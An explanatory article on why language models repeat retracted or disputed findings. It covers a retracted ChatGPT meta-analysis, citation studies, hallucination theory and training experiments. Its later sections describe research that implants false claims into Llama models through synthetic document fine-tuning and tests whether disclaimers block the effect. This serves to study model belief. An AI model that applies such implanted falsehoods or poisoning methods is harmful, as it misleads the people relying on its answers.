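# How language models handle retracted, disputed and unverified claims

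## Retractions, disputes and how language models store claims

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing writing, including books, websites, news and scientific articles. People now ask these models factual questions, including questions about research findings. Many claims in the training collections have since been challenged, corrected or withdrawn, usually in a separate document and often years later. Whether a model's answers reflect the later document as well as the earlier one depends partly on how the two circulate and partly on how the model learns from and uses text.

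### A paper on ChatGPT and learning

Wang and Fan's *The effect of ChatGPT on students’ learning performance* appeared in the Springer Nature journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* on 6 May 2025 and was withdrawn less than a year later. The paper was a meta-analysis in which Wang and Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, pooled the results of 51 studies published between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and February 2025. They reported a large positive effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate effects on students' perception of their learning (0.456) and on higher-order thinking (0.457). The statistic g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.867 means the average ChatGPT user scored higher than about 81% of the comparison group.

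In 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), Ben Williamson, who researches digital education at the University of Edinburgh, recalls that the paper had almost 400,000 visits within a month and that influential people on social media shared it as good evidence. Jacobs reports in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted* that the paper had more than 500 citations when it was retracted, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals.

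Williamson criticised the paper on his blog within weeks. A month later Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, posted a detailed critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. They described numerous errors in the numbers that Wang and Fan had taken from the underlying studies, wrote that two weeks of correspondence with the pair had resolved nothing, and asked the editors to consider retraction. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that Wang and Fan's chart of results pointed to an effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867. An effect of 0.5 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 69% of the comparison group. Their pool of studies also included one that a publisher had already retracted.

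Springer Nature withdrew the paper on 22 April 2026, according to CDR.cz's Czech news report *ChatGPT měl zlepšovat výsledky studentů. Renomovaný časopis teď studii stáhl*, though Plagiarism Today puts the retraction in May. In the short notice, as 404 Media quotes it, the editor cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", wrote that these undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and added that the authors had not replied to correspondence. The editor did not specify the discrepancies, so readers have to find the Norwegian critique to learn the reasons.

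### What a claim's status is

A claim's status is its standing at a given date. Five labels cover most cases.

| Status | What gives a claim this status | Where a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Someone independent checked it and the result held | The report of the check |
| Unverified | Nobody has published a check | Usually nowhere, since no such document exists |
| Disputed | A credible source contradicts it or challenges its basis | The rival source, seldom the original |
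| Corrected | The author or publisher changed part of it | A correction notice, sometimes a revised text |
| Retracted | The publisher withdrew the paper that reported it | A retraction notice and the journal's page for the paper |

A retraction is something a publisher does on a particular day, and anyone can later look up whether it happened. A dispute is a disagreement between sources, so someone who has only one of them cannot see it, and no official body announces when it begins or ends. An unverified claim is one that hasn't been checked, and authors rarely say so in the sentence that states it.

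Publishers also have an intermediate step, the expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper is in doubt while an investigation continues. The paper's claim is then disputed, and the publisher is the source of the doubt. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) excluded these notices from their count of retractions. They also excluded corrections, reasoning that a correction addresses minor problems and leaves the rest of a study intact.

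The headline claim, that ChatGPT has a large positive effect on learning performance, moved through several of these statuses. In its first days it had passed the journal's peer review, but no outsider had published a check of the numbers. By the summer of 2025 it was disputed, and since April 2026 it has been retracted. Its wording stayed the same throughout, so a reader could not tell from the sentence alone whether it was unchecked, disputed or retracted.

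Retraction also doesn't reliably show that a claim is false. Publishers retract whole papers, which can contain many true claims that people repeat individually. Shi and colleagues separate retractions for fraud or error, which bear directly on the findings, from retractions over authorship or ethics, which need not mean that the findings are wrong. For example, a sound result is still sound if someone plagiarizes it. In the Wikipedia data they modelled, papers retracted for fraud or error accounted for only about half of the citations. The other half includes retractions with no recorded reason, so it cannot all be counted as harmless.

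Even a retraction for error may leave the underlying question open. The withdrawal of Wang and Fan's paper removed some support for the idea that ChatGPT helps students learn, but it did not show that ChatGPT has no effect. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than others. Williamson notes in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that they still think a positive effect is plausible, but that the existing studies cannot establish it. A careful answer to a student's question would therefore include both the uncertainty about the effect and the fact that a much-cited paper reporting a large one no longer counts as evidence.

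A paper that has not been retracted may still have serious flaws. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana. O'Neill examined 14 of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, all of which reported benefits, and found serious conceptual and statistical flaws. Some of the pooled experiments did not isolate the effect of AI. In one, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI outscored students who had no study sessions. Together, the 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month. O'Neill's audit is a preprint, posted before peer review. But if he is even roughly right, the one retraction in this literature happened because two people complained persistently about one paper, and a reader who checks only for retractions will miss comparable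 faults in others.

### How publishers record a retraction

A publisher can mark a retraction by adding "RETRACTED:" to the start of the paper's title. Anyone who copies the new title also copies the mark, but copies made before the change don't have it.

The publisher also issues a retraction notice, which has its own page and links to the withdrawn paper. Indexes then record the link. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, gives retracted papers a special publication type and a field that points to the notice. Specialist databases collect the same information across publishers. The largest, Retraction Watch, lists each paper's identifier, retraction date and reason for retraction.

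Retraction records contain some mistakes. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched PubMed for retracted papers and got 7,813 results. Four were mislabeled retraction notices, and 47 papers had no year of retraction. These errors are rare. The bigger problem is that a retraction is recorded in a title, a notice and a database entry, which are all separate from the sentences where other people restate the finding.

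Of the retractions that Hsiao and Schneider could date, 55% came within two years of publication, but some took much longer, and in 2020 a publisher withdrew a paper from 1975. Retraction seems to take longer for papers cited on Wikipedia, where the median gap after publication is more than five years in Shi and colleagues' data. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked online mentions over nearly ten years and found that online attention to most of the papers had run out before they were retracted. After publication, these papers had drawn more attention than papers that were never retracted, even in news outlets and knowledge repositories, where editors select what appears.

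### Where the mark gets lost

Retracted papers stay in circulation most simply through copies. Authors post preprints, universities keep papers in repositories, and researchers save files on their own machines. A publisher can change the page on its own site but has no direct control over these copies. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Secret Life of Retracted Articles* describes retracted papers persisting in such places for years. News stories and social media posts can also go uncorrected. A news story about the ChatGPT paper from May 2025 was written before the retraction, so it doesn't mention it unless someone has updated the story.

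Researchers have measured later citations much more closely. Hsiao and Schneider gathered 169,434 citations to the 7,813 papers in PubMed. From a large open-access archive, they also extracted 48,134 "citation contexts", the sentences or table cells that mention a retracted paper. They counted a context as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave citing authors some time to learn of it. They then searched each context and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for papers that also cited the retraction notice, and manually reviewed every match.

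Of 13,252 post-retraction contexts, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The counting rule was generous, because one acknowledgement anywhere in an article made all of that article's mentions count. The search used cue words and may have missed unusual phrasings, but it would have to miss a great many to raise that share much. The positions of the citations also changed little after retraction. Authors still mostly cited the papers in introductions and discussions, where they tend to set out what a field already knows.

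There is another way to read these figures that matters for anything trained on the whole archive. Old articles do not disappear when new ones come out. The same collection holds 28,439 contexts from before the year of retraction, and their authors could not have mentioned an event that had not happened. If those are added to the 13,252, the share of mentions that carry the mark drops below 2%. (This leaves out contexts from the year of retraction itself, which Hsiao and Schneider did not sort in this way.)

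Papers that cite a retracted study are more likely to acknowledge the retraction if the case is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider's survey of earlier work includes Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. The share of citations that acknowledged the retraction rose from 38% in 2005 to 2010 to 72% in 2011 to 2018. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the share was 47.5%. A scandal produces a large body of writing in which the claim and its withdrawal appear together, while most retractions produce little more than a notice.

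The retraction mark can also be lost when a claim is cited indirectly. Hsiao and Schneider recount a case study of one retracted paper, in which 35 later articles described its methods or results and 161 further articles cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their reference lists would not have revealed the problem. Wang and Fan's meta-analysis is part of a similar chain, since it includes a retracted study and several hundred papers cite it.

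Wikipedia articles can cite retracted papers for years without a warning, even though anyone can edit them. Shi and colleagues traced 833 retracted papers across 900 English-language articles, for a total of 1,181 pairs of paper and article. Editors had added 51.5% of these citations before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% noted the retraction from the start. The citations that needed repair stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, and those to papers with more academic citations took longer to fix.

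For that figure, Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or put a warning in the body of the article. Warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list did not qualify on their own, although flagged citations tended to get fixed sooner. This strict definition suits a study of what ordinary readers see, but counting any warning on the page would give a lower estimate of the problem.

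Adding a warning to a Wikipedia article keeps the claim and its status together. Removing the claim makes the current article safer for its readers, but it leaves no statement that anyone withdrew the claim, and older copies on other sites and in archives still contain it. This hardly matters to someone reading Wikipedia today, but it matters more for a language model, because its developers may have collected both versions or only the older one.

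### What a language model stores

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns by next-token prediction. It receives stretches of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. After training this way on an enormous body of text, the model can continue a sentence about grammar, French history or the effect of ChatGPT on learning.

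Fine-tuning takes place after a model's initial training and uses a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions in a certain way. Researchers also use it to insert particular claims into a model and study the effects.

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Training on many texts shapes all the weights together, so they hold no separate copy of each document that could be marked as retracted, the way a librarian can stamp a withdrawn paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, writes that models learn associations through repeated exposure. In his test, three models working offline missed more than 80% of 161 prominent retracted articles.

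Parametric knowledge also ends at the training cutoff, the date when developers stop collecting text, unless someone trains the model further. If the cutoff was the end of 2025, the training data could include Wang and Fan's paper, the posts that praised it, many of the papers that cite it and the Norwegian critique, but not the retraction, which came four months later. From its weights, the model could at best report a dispute. If the cutoff was in the summer of 2026, the data could also include the retraction notice, which would be a few sentences among hundreds of documents that repeat the finding.

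A model can draw on its context as well as its weights when it answers. The context is the text the model receives at that time, which includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents supplied with them, such as a paper the user pastes in. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or a chosen collection for relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. Because the search happens when the user asks the question, it can bring in a retraction from last week without any change to the weights.

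A search can also return a page that does not mention the retraction, such as the entry for Wang and Fan's paper in a University of Regensburg knowledge base. Its one-sentence description reports that ChatGPT had positive effects on performance, perception and higher-order thinking. A search for evidence on ChatGPT and learning could return that entry, the journal's own page with the retraction notice, a preprint of the critique, or one of the several hundred papers that cite the study. If none of the returned documents records the retraction, the model can draw only on its weights for that information.

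## Why next-token prediction does not separate a claim from its status

During pretraining, a program adjusts a model's weights to lower one number, the cross-entropy loss. Each token in the training text adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token from the text before it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a token that the model expected with 90% probability, 0.69 at 50% and 4.61 at 1%. The loss for a whole document x, made up of tokens t₁ to tₘ, is the sum of these penalties:

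loss(x) = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − … − log p(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a word follows a passage 70% of the time, the best probability to give it is 70%.

The next-token prediction loss depends only on the tokens and the probabilities the model assigns to them. It has no term for whether a claim is still accepted, so a sentence from a withdrawn paper adds the same loss as it would if the paper were sound. A document's date and publisher affect the loss only if they appear in the text.

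Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the training losses on a document's tokens add up to the loss on the whole document. A model that predicted entire documents at once would therefore have the same objective. If this objective is a problem, the problem is matching the text, not predicting it one token at a time.

### An example with 100 documents

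In an invented example, 100 documents mention a finding that compound K lowers blood pressure. Ninety assert the finding and ten report that a journal retracted it. For simplicity, every document contains the words "The finding on compound K", followed by "holds" in the ninety and "no longer stands" in the ten.

Some documents also contain a cue, the word "editors", which comes before the key sentence in nine of the ten retraction reports and one of the ninety assertions. An ideal predictor, whose probabilities match these documents exactly, would then behave as follows.

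| Text before the key sentence | Matching documents | "holds" | "no longer stands" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 assertions, 10 retraction reports | 90% | 10% |
| A passage with the word "editors" | 1 assertion, 9 retraction reports | 10% | 90% |
| A passage without the word "editors" | 89 assertions, 1 retraction report | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Training rewards a model for learning the cue. A model that always gives "holds" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33 on the choice between the two endings, and a model that uses the cue reduces this to 0.09. A model that gives the up-to-date answer, "no longer stands", a probability of 99% in every context has an average loss of 4.15, so training would push it back towards "holds".

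People who haven't heard of a retraction don't mention it when they ask about a finding. Their questions therefore resemble the passages without the cue, where the ideal predictor is least likely to mention the retraction. Ten reports in a hundred is also a high estimate, since the share that mentioned the retraction in Hsiao and Schneider's data was below 2%.

In the example so far, retraction reports and assertions share a sentence, but a real notice may have little wording in common with the documents that repeat the finding. Suppose the ten reports are notices that open with "The editors retract the following article", and that the question "Does compound K lower blood pressure?" appears only in thirty of the asserting documents, each time followed by "Yes". The ideal predictor then answers "Yes" with 100% probability. It also predicts the rest of the notice perfectly when given the opening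 words. These predictions don't conflict, because they are probabilities for different contexts, and the loss doesn't penalize making both.

A model uses the same weights to predict the text of a retraction notice and to answer a question about the retracted claim, so training on the notice can change the answer as a side effect. Many questions also appear in no training document, so the training loss does not determine their answers. Those answers depend on how the model generalizes from similar text, which only experiments can establish.

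### Why a model trained on true text still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mathematically connects the cross-entropy loss to hallucinations, which are plausible, confident statements by a model that are false or unsupported. The paper shows that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides the plausible strings of text a model might produce into a set of valid strings, V, and a set of errors, E. It assumes that all the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to strings in E.

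Next they define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid strings drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each one correctly. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues write err_iiv for the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, and prove that

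err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a sense explained below.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 30% of the possible errors. Each has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 30% of the model's output. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid strings that make up 20% of the training text. A calibrated model then puts about 20% of its output at or below the threshold. If valid strings are few compared with errors, they can account for very little of that 20%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must be errors. The model's total error rate is therefore at least close to 50%, twice the classifier's average error rate of 25%.

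δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. If the difference weren't zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the loss. Training on cross-entropy therefore tends to make δ small, and when δ is small, the other terms force errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids errors, but it matches the training text poorly and has a high loss.

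The bound is only informative where valid and invalid strings are hard to tell apart. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. No pattern links a person's name to a date, and each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model cannot work out a birthday that never appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such birthdays there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples, so a calibrated model would still get at least about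 18% wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had reached a similar bound in 2023 with a different argument. They showed that a calibrated model asked to generate arbitrary facts, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, must produce false statements about such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear once in its training data. Their analysis did not include prompts or the option to say "I don't know". The 2025 argument includes both and derives the earlier result as a special case. It covers only base models, and Kalai and colleagues think later training could remove many of the remaining errors. They attribute the persistence of these errors to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

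### Retractions and a fixed set of valid statements

Training data may repeat a much-cited retracted claim hundreds of times, unlike a birthday that appears in one obituary, so a model that states the claim is not guessing. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that appear there more than once. They use references to publications as an example, since even an uncited article usually appears in several indexes and on its author's website. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect a model to invent the finding of a well-known retracted paper. The model may instead cause a problem by accurately repeating the retracted finding.

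Das and Srivastava make this limit explicit in *Innovation* (2026). The framework of Kalai and Vempala has no semantic notion of truth, because a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia is a fact, and a hallucination is a statement absent from it. Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They prove that, within this framework, hallucination requires innovation and innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. Repeating a retracted claim from the training data requires no innovation, so it does not count as hallucination. A program that copied random sentences from its training data would never hallucinate in this sense, but in the invented example it would still output the finding on compound K nine times out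 of ten.

The 2025 argument distinguishes valid strings from errors independently of the data, but it treats that division as fixed. A model trained before the retraction on the ninety documents that assert the finding will repeat it as current. If presenting a retracted finding as current counts as an error, the model's error rate on this question goes from zero to 100% when the journal retracts the paper, although its weights and calibration stay the same. The training text now includes errors, which the theorem assumes it does not. Kalai and colleagues discuss errors in training data under "garbage in, garbage out", and say they give no formal treatment because the effect is evident. They expect real models, trained on flawed text, to do worse than their bounds, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

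Adding a date to each question would partly fix this. "Had the journal retracted the paper by May 2025?" has an answer that never changes, and so does the same question about May 2026. The retraction then becomes a separate fact, with its own count of appearances in the training data. If the retraction date appears only once, in a single notice, the bound applies much as it does to birthdays, because there are many possible wrong dates.

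The bound doesn't apply in the same way to whether the paper has been retracted. That question has only one wrong answer, and with so few possible errors the correction terms are large enough to make the bound uninformative. For questions with two options, Kalai and colleagues prove instead that the error rate is at least the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve. If some setting of the weights could classify every paper correctly, that minimum is zero, so the theorem allows for a pretrained model that reports retractions correctly but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

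### The case against the objective

Models may repeat withdrawn claims because the training objective does not reward true statements over false ones. This is hard to test on ordinary text, where true and false statements also differ in how often they appear and who writes them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed those differences by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a false rule produced the same kind of error in every problem of a given type.

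Krestnikov then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the combined probability of the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% against random errors. It scored 48.8% against the consistent false rule, falling below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. The more usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, and on this test the largest model scored 87.4% for random errors. That figure is misleading because the probability of random errors is spread over many different strings, so the correct solution is usually more probable than any one of them.

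A retracted finding resembles the consistent false rule more than the random errors, because people who repeat it make roughly the same claim and their documents support each other. If anything, the truth should be easier for a model to learn in mathematics, since correct solutions follow general rules and an isolated medical result may not.

The experiment is a preprint by a single author, and its models are tiny compared with commercial ones. There was also an exception when a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. In that case the 86-million-weight model gave the correct version 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. Two experiments also failed to show why models favour truth over random error. The results are good evidence that the objective does not reliably filter out consistent falsehoods, but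 they don't show that it never can.

### The case for learning status from sources

A predictor can also lower its loss by inferring what kind of document it is processing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions by one author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Setting that internal state to the average for one type of author made the network write that type's propositions 89% of the time.

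An author's earlier statements help to predict later ones, so a network learns to use them. Training also favors tracking a claim's status wherever writers mark it consistently. For example, many documents say that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, but discussions of him also mention Arthur Conan Doyle, novels, actors and the word "fictional". A model that separates fiction from biography predicts all of these documents better. It can then continue a Holmes story in one context and explain in another that he never existed, with no change to the training objective. On this view, models have trouble with retracted papers because the training data lacks similar signals about them.

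Learning to model sources did not give the network in Andreas's experiment a single set of beliefs. Without a cue, it produced articles by all three types of author in roughly equal numbers. A model could likewise learn how people write about a finding before and after its retraction, and still be no more likely to give the later version when a user asks a plain question.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes one way such a preference could arise. It suggests that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model can group these sources into a "truthful persona". A model that adopts this persona would answer truthfully even on topics where the training data is mixed.

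Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a model from 2023, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58%, according to human graders. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain. Because the training answers contained no facts useful for the test questions, the researchers infer that fine-tuning activated a general tendency already in the model.

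A model could also improve on TruthfulQA simply by learning to disagree, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. The paper acknowledges part of this explanation. On a second set of misconceptions, human graders found a rise only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more informative about what training text must contain. They invented authors who wrote arithmetic equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, some authors almost always used the true meanings, and a model trained on it correctly extended a truthful author's habits to an operator that author had never used. In the other dataset, each of the main authors was truthful about a different mixture of operators. The training data still included true equations for every operator,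 but the model gave mostly false answers for the most truthful of the authors it had to generalize about. The data therefore had to contain both true statements and a sign that the same authors tended to be right across operators.

### Whether source cues would expose a retracted claim

Retracted papers are a difficult case for the persona account because they come from the sources that a truthful persona should include. A model that had learned to treat formal, widely cited sources as reliable could favour Wang and Fan's finding over a blog post criticising it. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text by what most experts in a field agree on, and a paper that is later retracted can meet that standard for some time after publication.

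They also mention another possible route, which they did not test, in which a model learns from statements that fact-checking websites have labelled true or false. These labels are closer to a retraction notice, since they judge a particular claim and don't depend on the source's reputation.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show that a model can learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without cues from style. Their explanation requires only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorized the usual answer for each subject, within about 1,000 batches. They developed an internal signal for whether the first statement was true only after about 7,500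 batches, and used it to adjust their confidence in the second. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta trained on ordinary text, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

In this account, however, a statement counts as true if it gives the most frequent answer in the training data, so the finding on compound K would count as true by ninety documents to ten. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weaker than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certainly false" occurred together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so an article that accurately denies a rumour also adds to the count.

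Any signal for truth that a model develops may also depend heavily on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models from four families by training classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the models' internal activity or output probabilities. On simple statements in their original wording, the classifiers for one Llama model scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell as typos, negation, unusual word order or translation made the statements less like the models' training text. Haller and colleagues trained new classifiers on the altered statements, so applying an old classifier to unfamiliar wording does not fully explain the decline. Scores also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly. A retraction notice and a user's question usually describe the same finding in different words,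 so a signal this sensitive to wording may not carry over from one to the other.

A model may misjudge a source even when it is told how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, Gemma and Qwen, on four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. A hint from a predictor that is right 25% of the time should have no effect, because that is no better than chance, and a hint from one that is right 0% of the time should rule out the hinted option. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. The experiment tested how models use their context, not what they learn in pretraining, but it is a reason to doubt that a model which can identify a source will also give it the right weight.

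Neither explanation is complete. The objective is not an absolute barrier, because it rewards a model for learning status when status helps to predict the text, as the Holmes example and Andreas's encyclopedia show. But better data would have to connect the retraction to the contexts in which people ask about the finding, not just include it somewhere, because the loss does not require a model to make that connection by itself. If sparse labelling is the main cause, then disclaimers beside the claim or tags that identify its source should change a model's answers. If models keep asserting a claim that their training documents consistently mark as false, more labelling of the same kind will not be enough.

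## Experiments that train models on false or labelled documents

To test whether a warning label keeps a model from learning a false claim, researchers can train the model on documents that assert the claim, with and without the label. In a common technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. The fine-tuned model learns by next-token prediction, as it did in pretraining.

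Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this technique to implant 24 false claims in Meta's assistant model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They usually trained a separate copy for each claim, then measured how deeply that copy believed it. Here, "believing" a claim means answering and acting as if it were true, whether or not the model has any experiences.

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model generated 40,000 documents from this description, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Both steps made the trained model less likely to bring up the claim when a user hadn't asked about it. Without them, a model trained on a false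 account of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, could mention that drug when a user asked how the US regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological conditions.

The claims fell into four classes.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | Conflict with what the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, since the training text ended earlier |
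| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but not basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

A retracted finding usually resembles the subtle claims more than the egregious ones, since expert reviewers found it plausible enough to publish. Plausible claims were also easier to implant. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer, relative to the true one, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of belief.

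### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues tested generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality is whether a model uses an implanted claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. One copy of the model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. In such tasks, the fine-tuned models often relied on the implanted claims, though less so on the egregious ones.

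Robustness is whether a model keeps the belief when challenged. The researchers told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over several turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the plausible claims and sometimes defended them with details from the synthetic documents. For comparison, the researchers put the same claims in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Models prompted this way readily used the claims in ordinary tasks but often abandoned them when challenged.

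A model could also apply a false claim in one test and reject it in another. The copy trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs. The researchers gave six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. It reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

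The third test, internal representation, compares a model's activations for the implanted claim with its activations for true statements. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent credibility of the documents. They replaced invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removed every name and affiliation, and found no effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. Belief depended most on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. These results count against the idea that a model automatically gives more weight to reputable sources. The test is limited, though, because each run changed all the documents together. No run included reliable and unreliable sources that disagreed, so training did not push the model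 to distinguish them.

### Adding a disclaimer to every document

Nothing in these documents cast doubt on the claim. In further experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts.

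Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims. For the more plausible claims, they had little or no effect.

When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer and recognised the contents as false. The researchers suggest two explanations. The model may not apply this ability during training, or it may recognise the falsehood and learn the claim anyway.

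More conspicuous warnings did not help either. One that began "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" also reduced belief only in egregious claims. The researchers then rewrote the material as conversations between a user and an assistant, with a warning at the start of the user's question or the assistant's reply, and found the same pattern. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before giving it the false documents, but this did not make the model more resistant to the technique.

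The training loss did not force this outcome, since a model could predict false statements after a disclaimer and keep its old answers everywhere else. The marker in the researchers' main experiments did make models less likely to mention the claim unprompted, but it had little effect on how they answered when asked about it.

A disclaimer at the top of a document resembles the word "RETRACTED:" in the title of a paper whose text has not changed, because in both cases one line of warning precedes hundreds of words that assert the finding. Every document in these experiments had the warning, whereas authors who cite retracted papers seldom mention the retraction. A shortage of warnings therefore cannot be the only reason models keep plausible false claims, at least under this kind of training.

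The scoring may have missed a smaller benefit, if disclaimers made the model more hesitant without changing the answer it preferred. For open-ended questions, a judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. A reader who asks about a disputed finding would want some hesitation.

### Training a model to pretend

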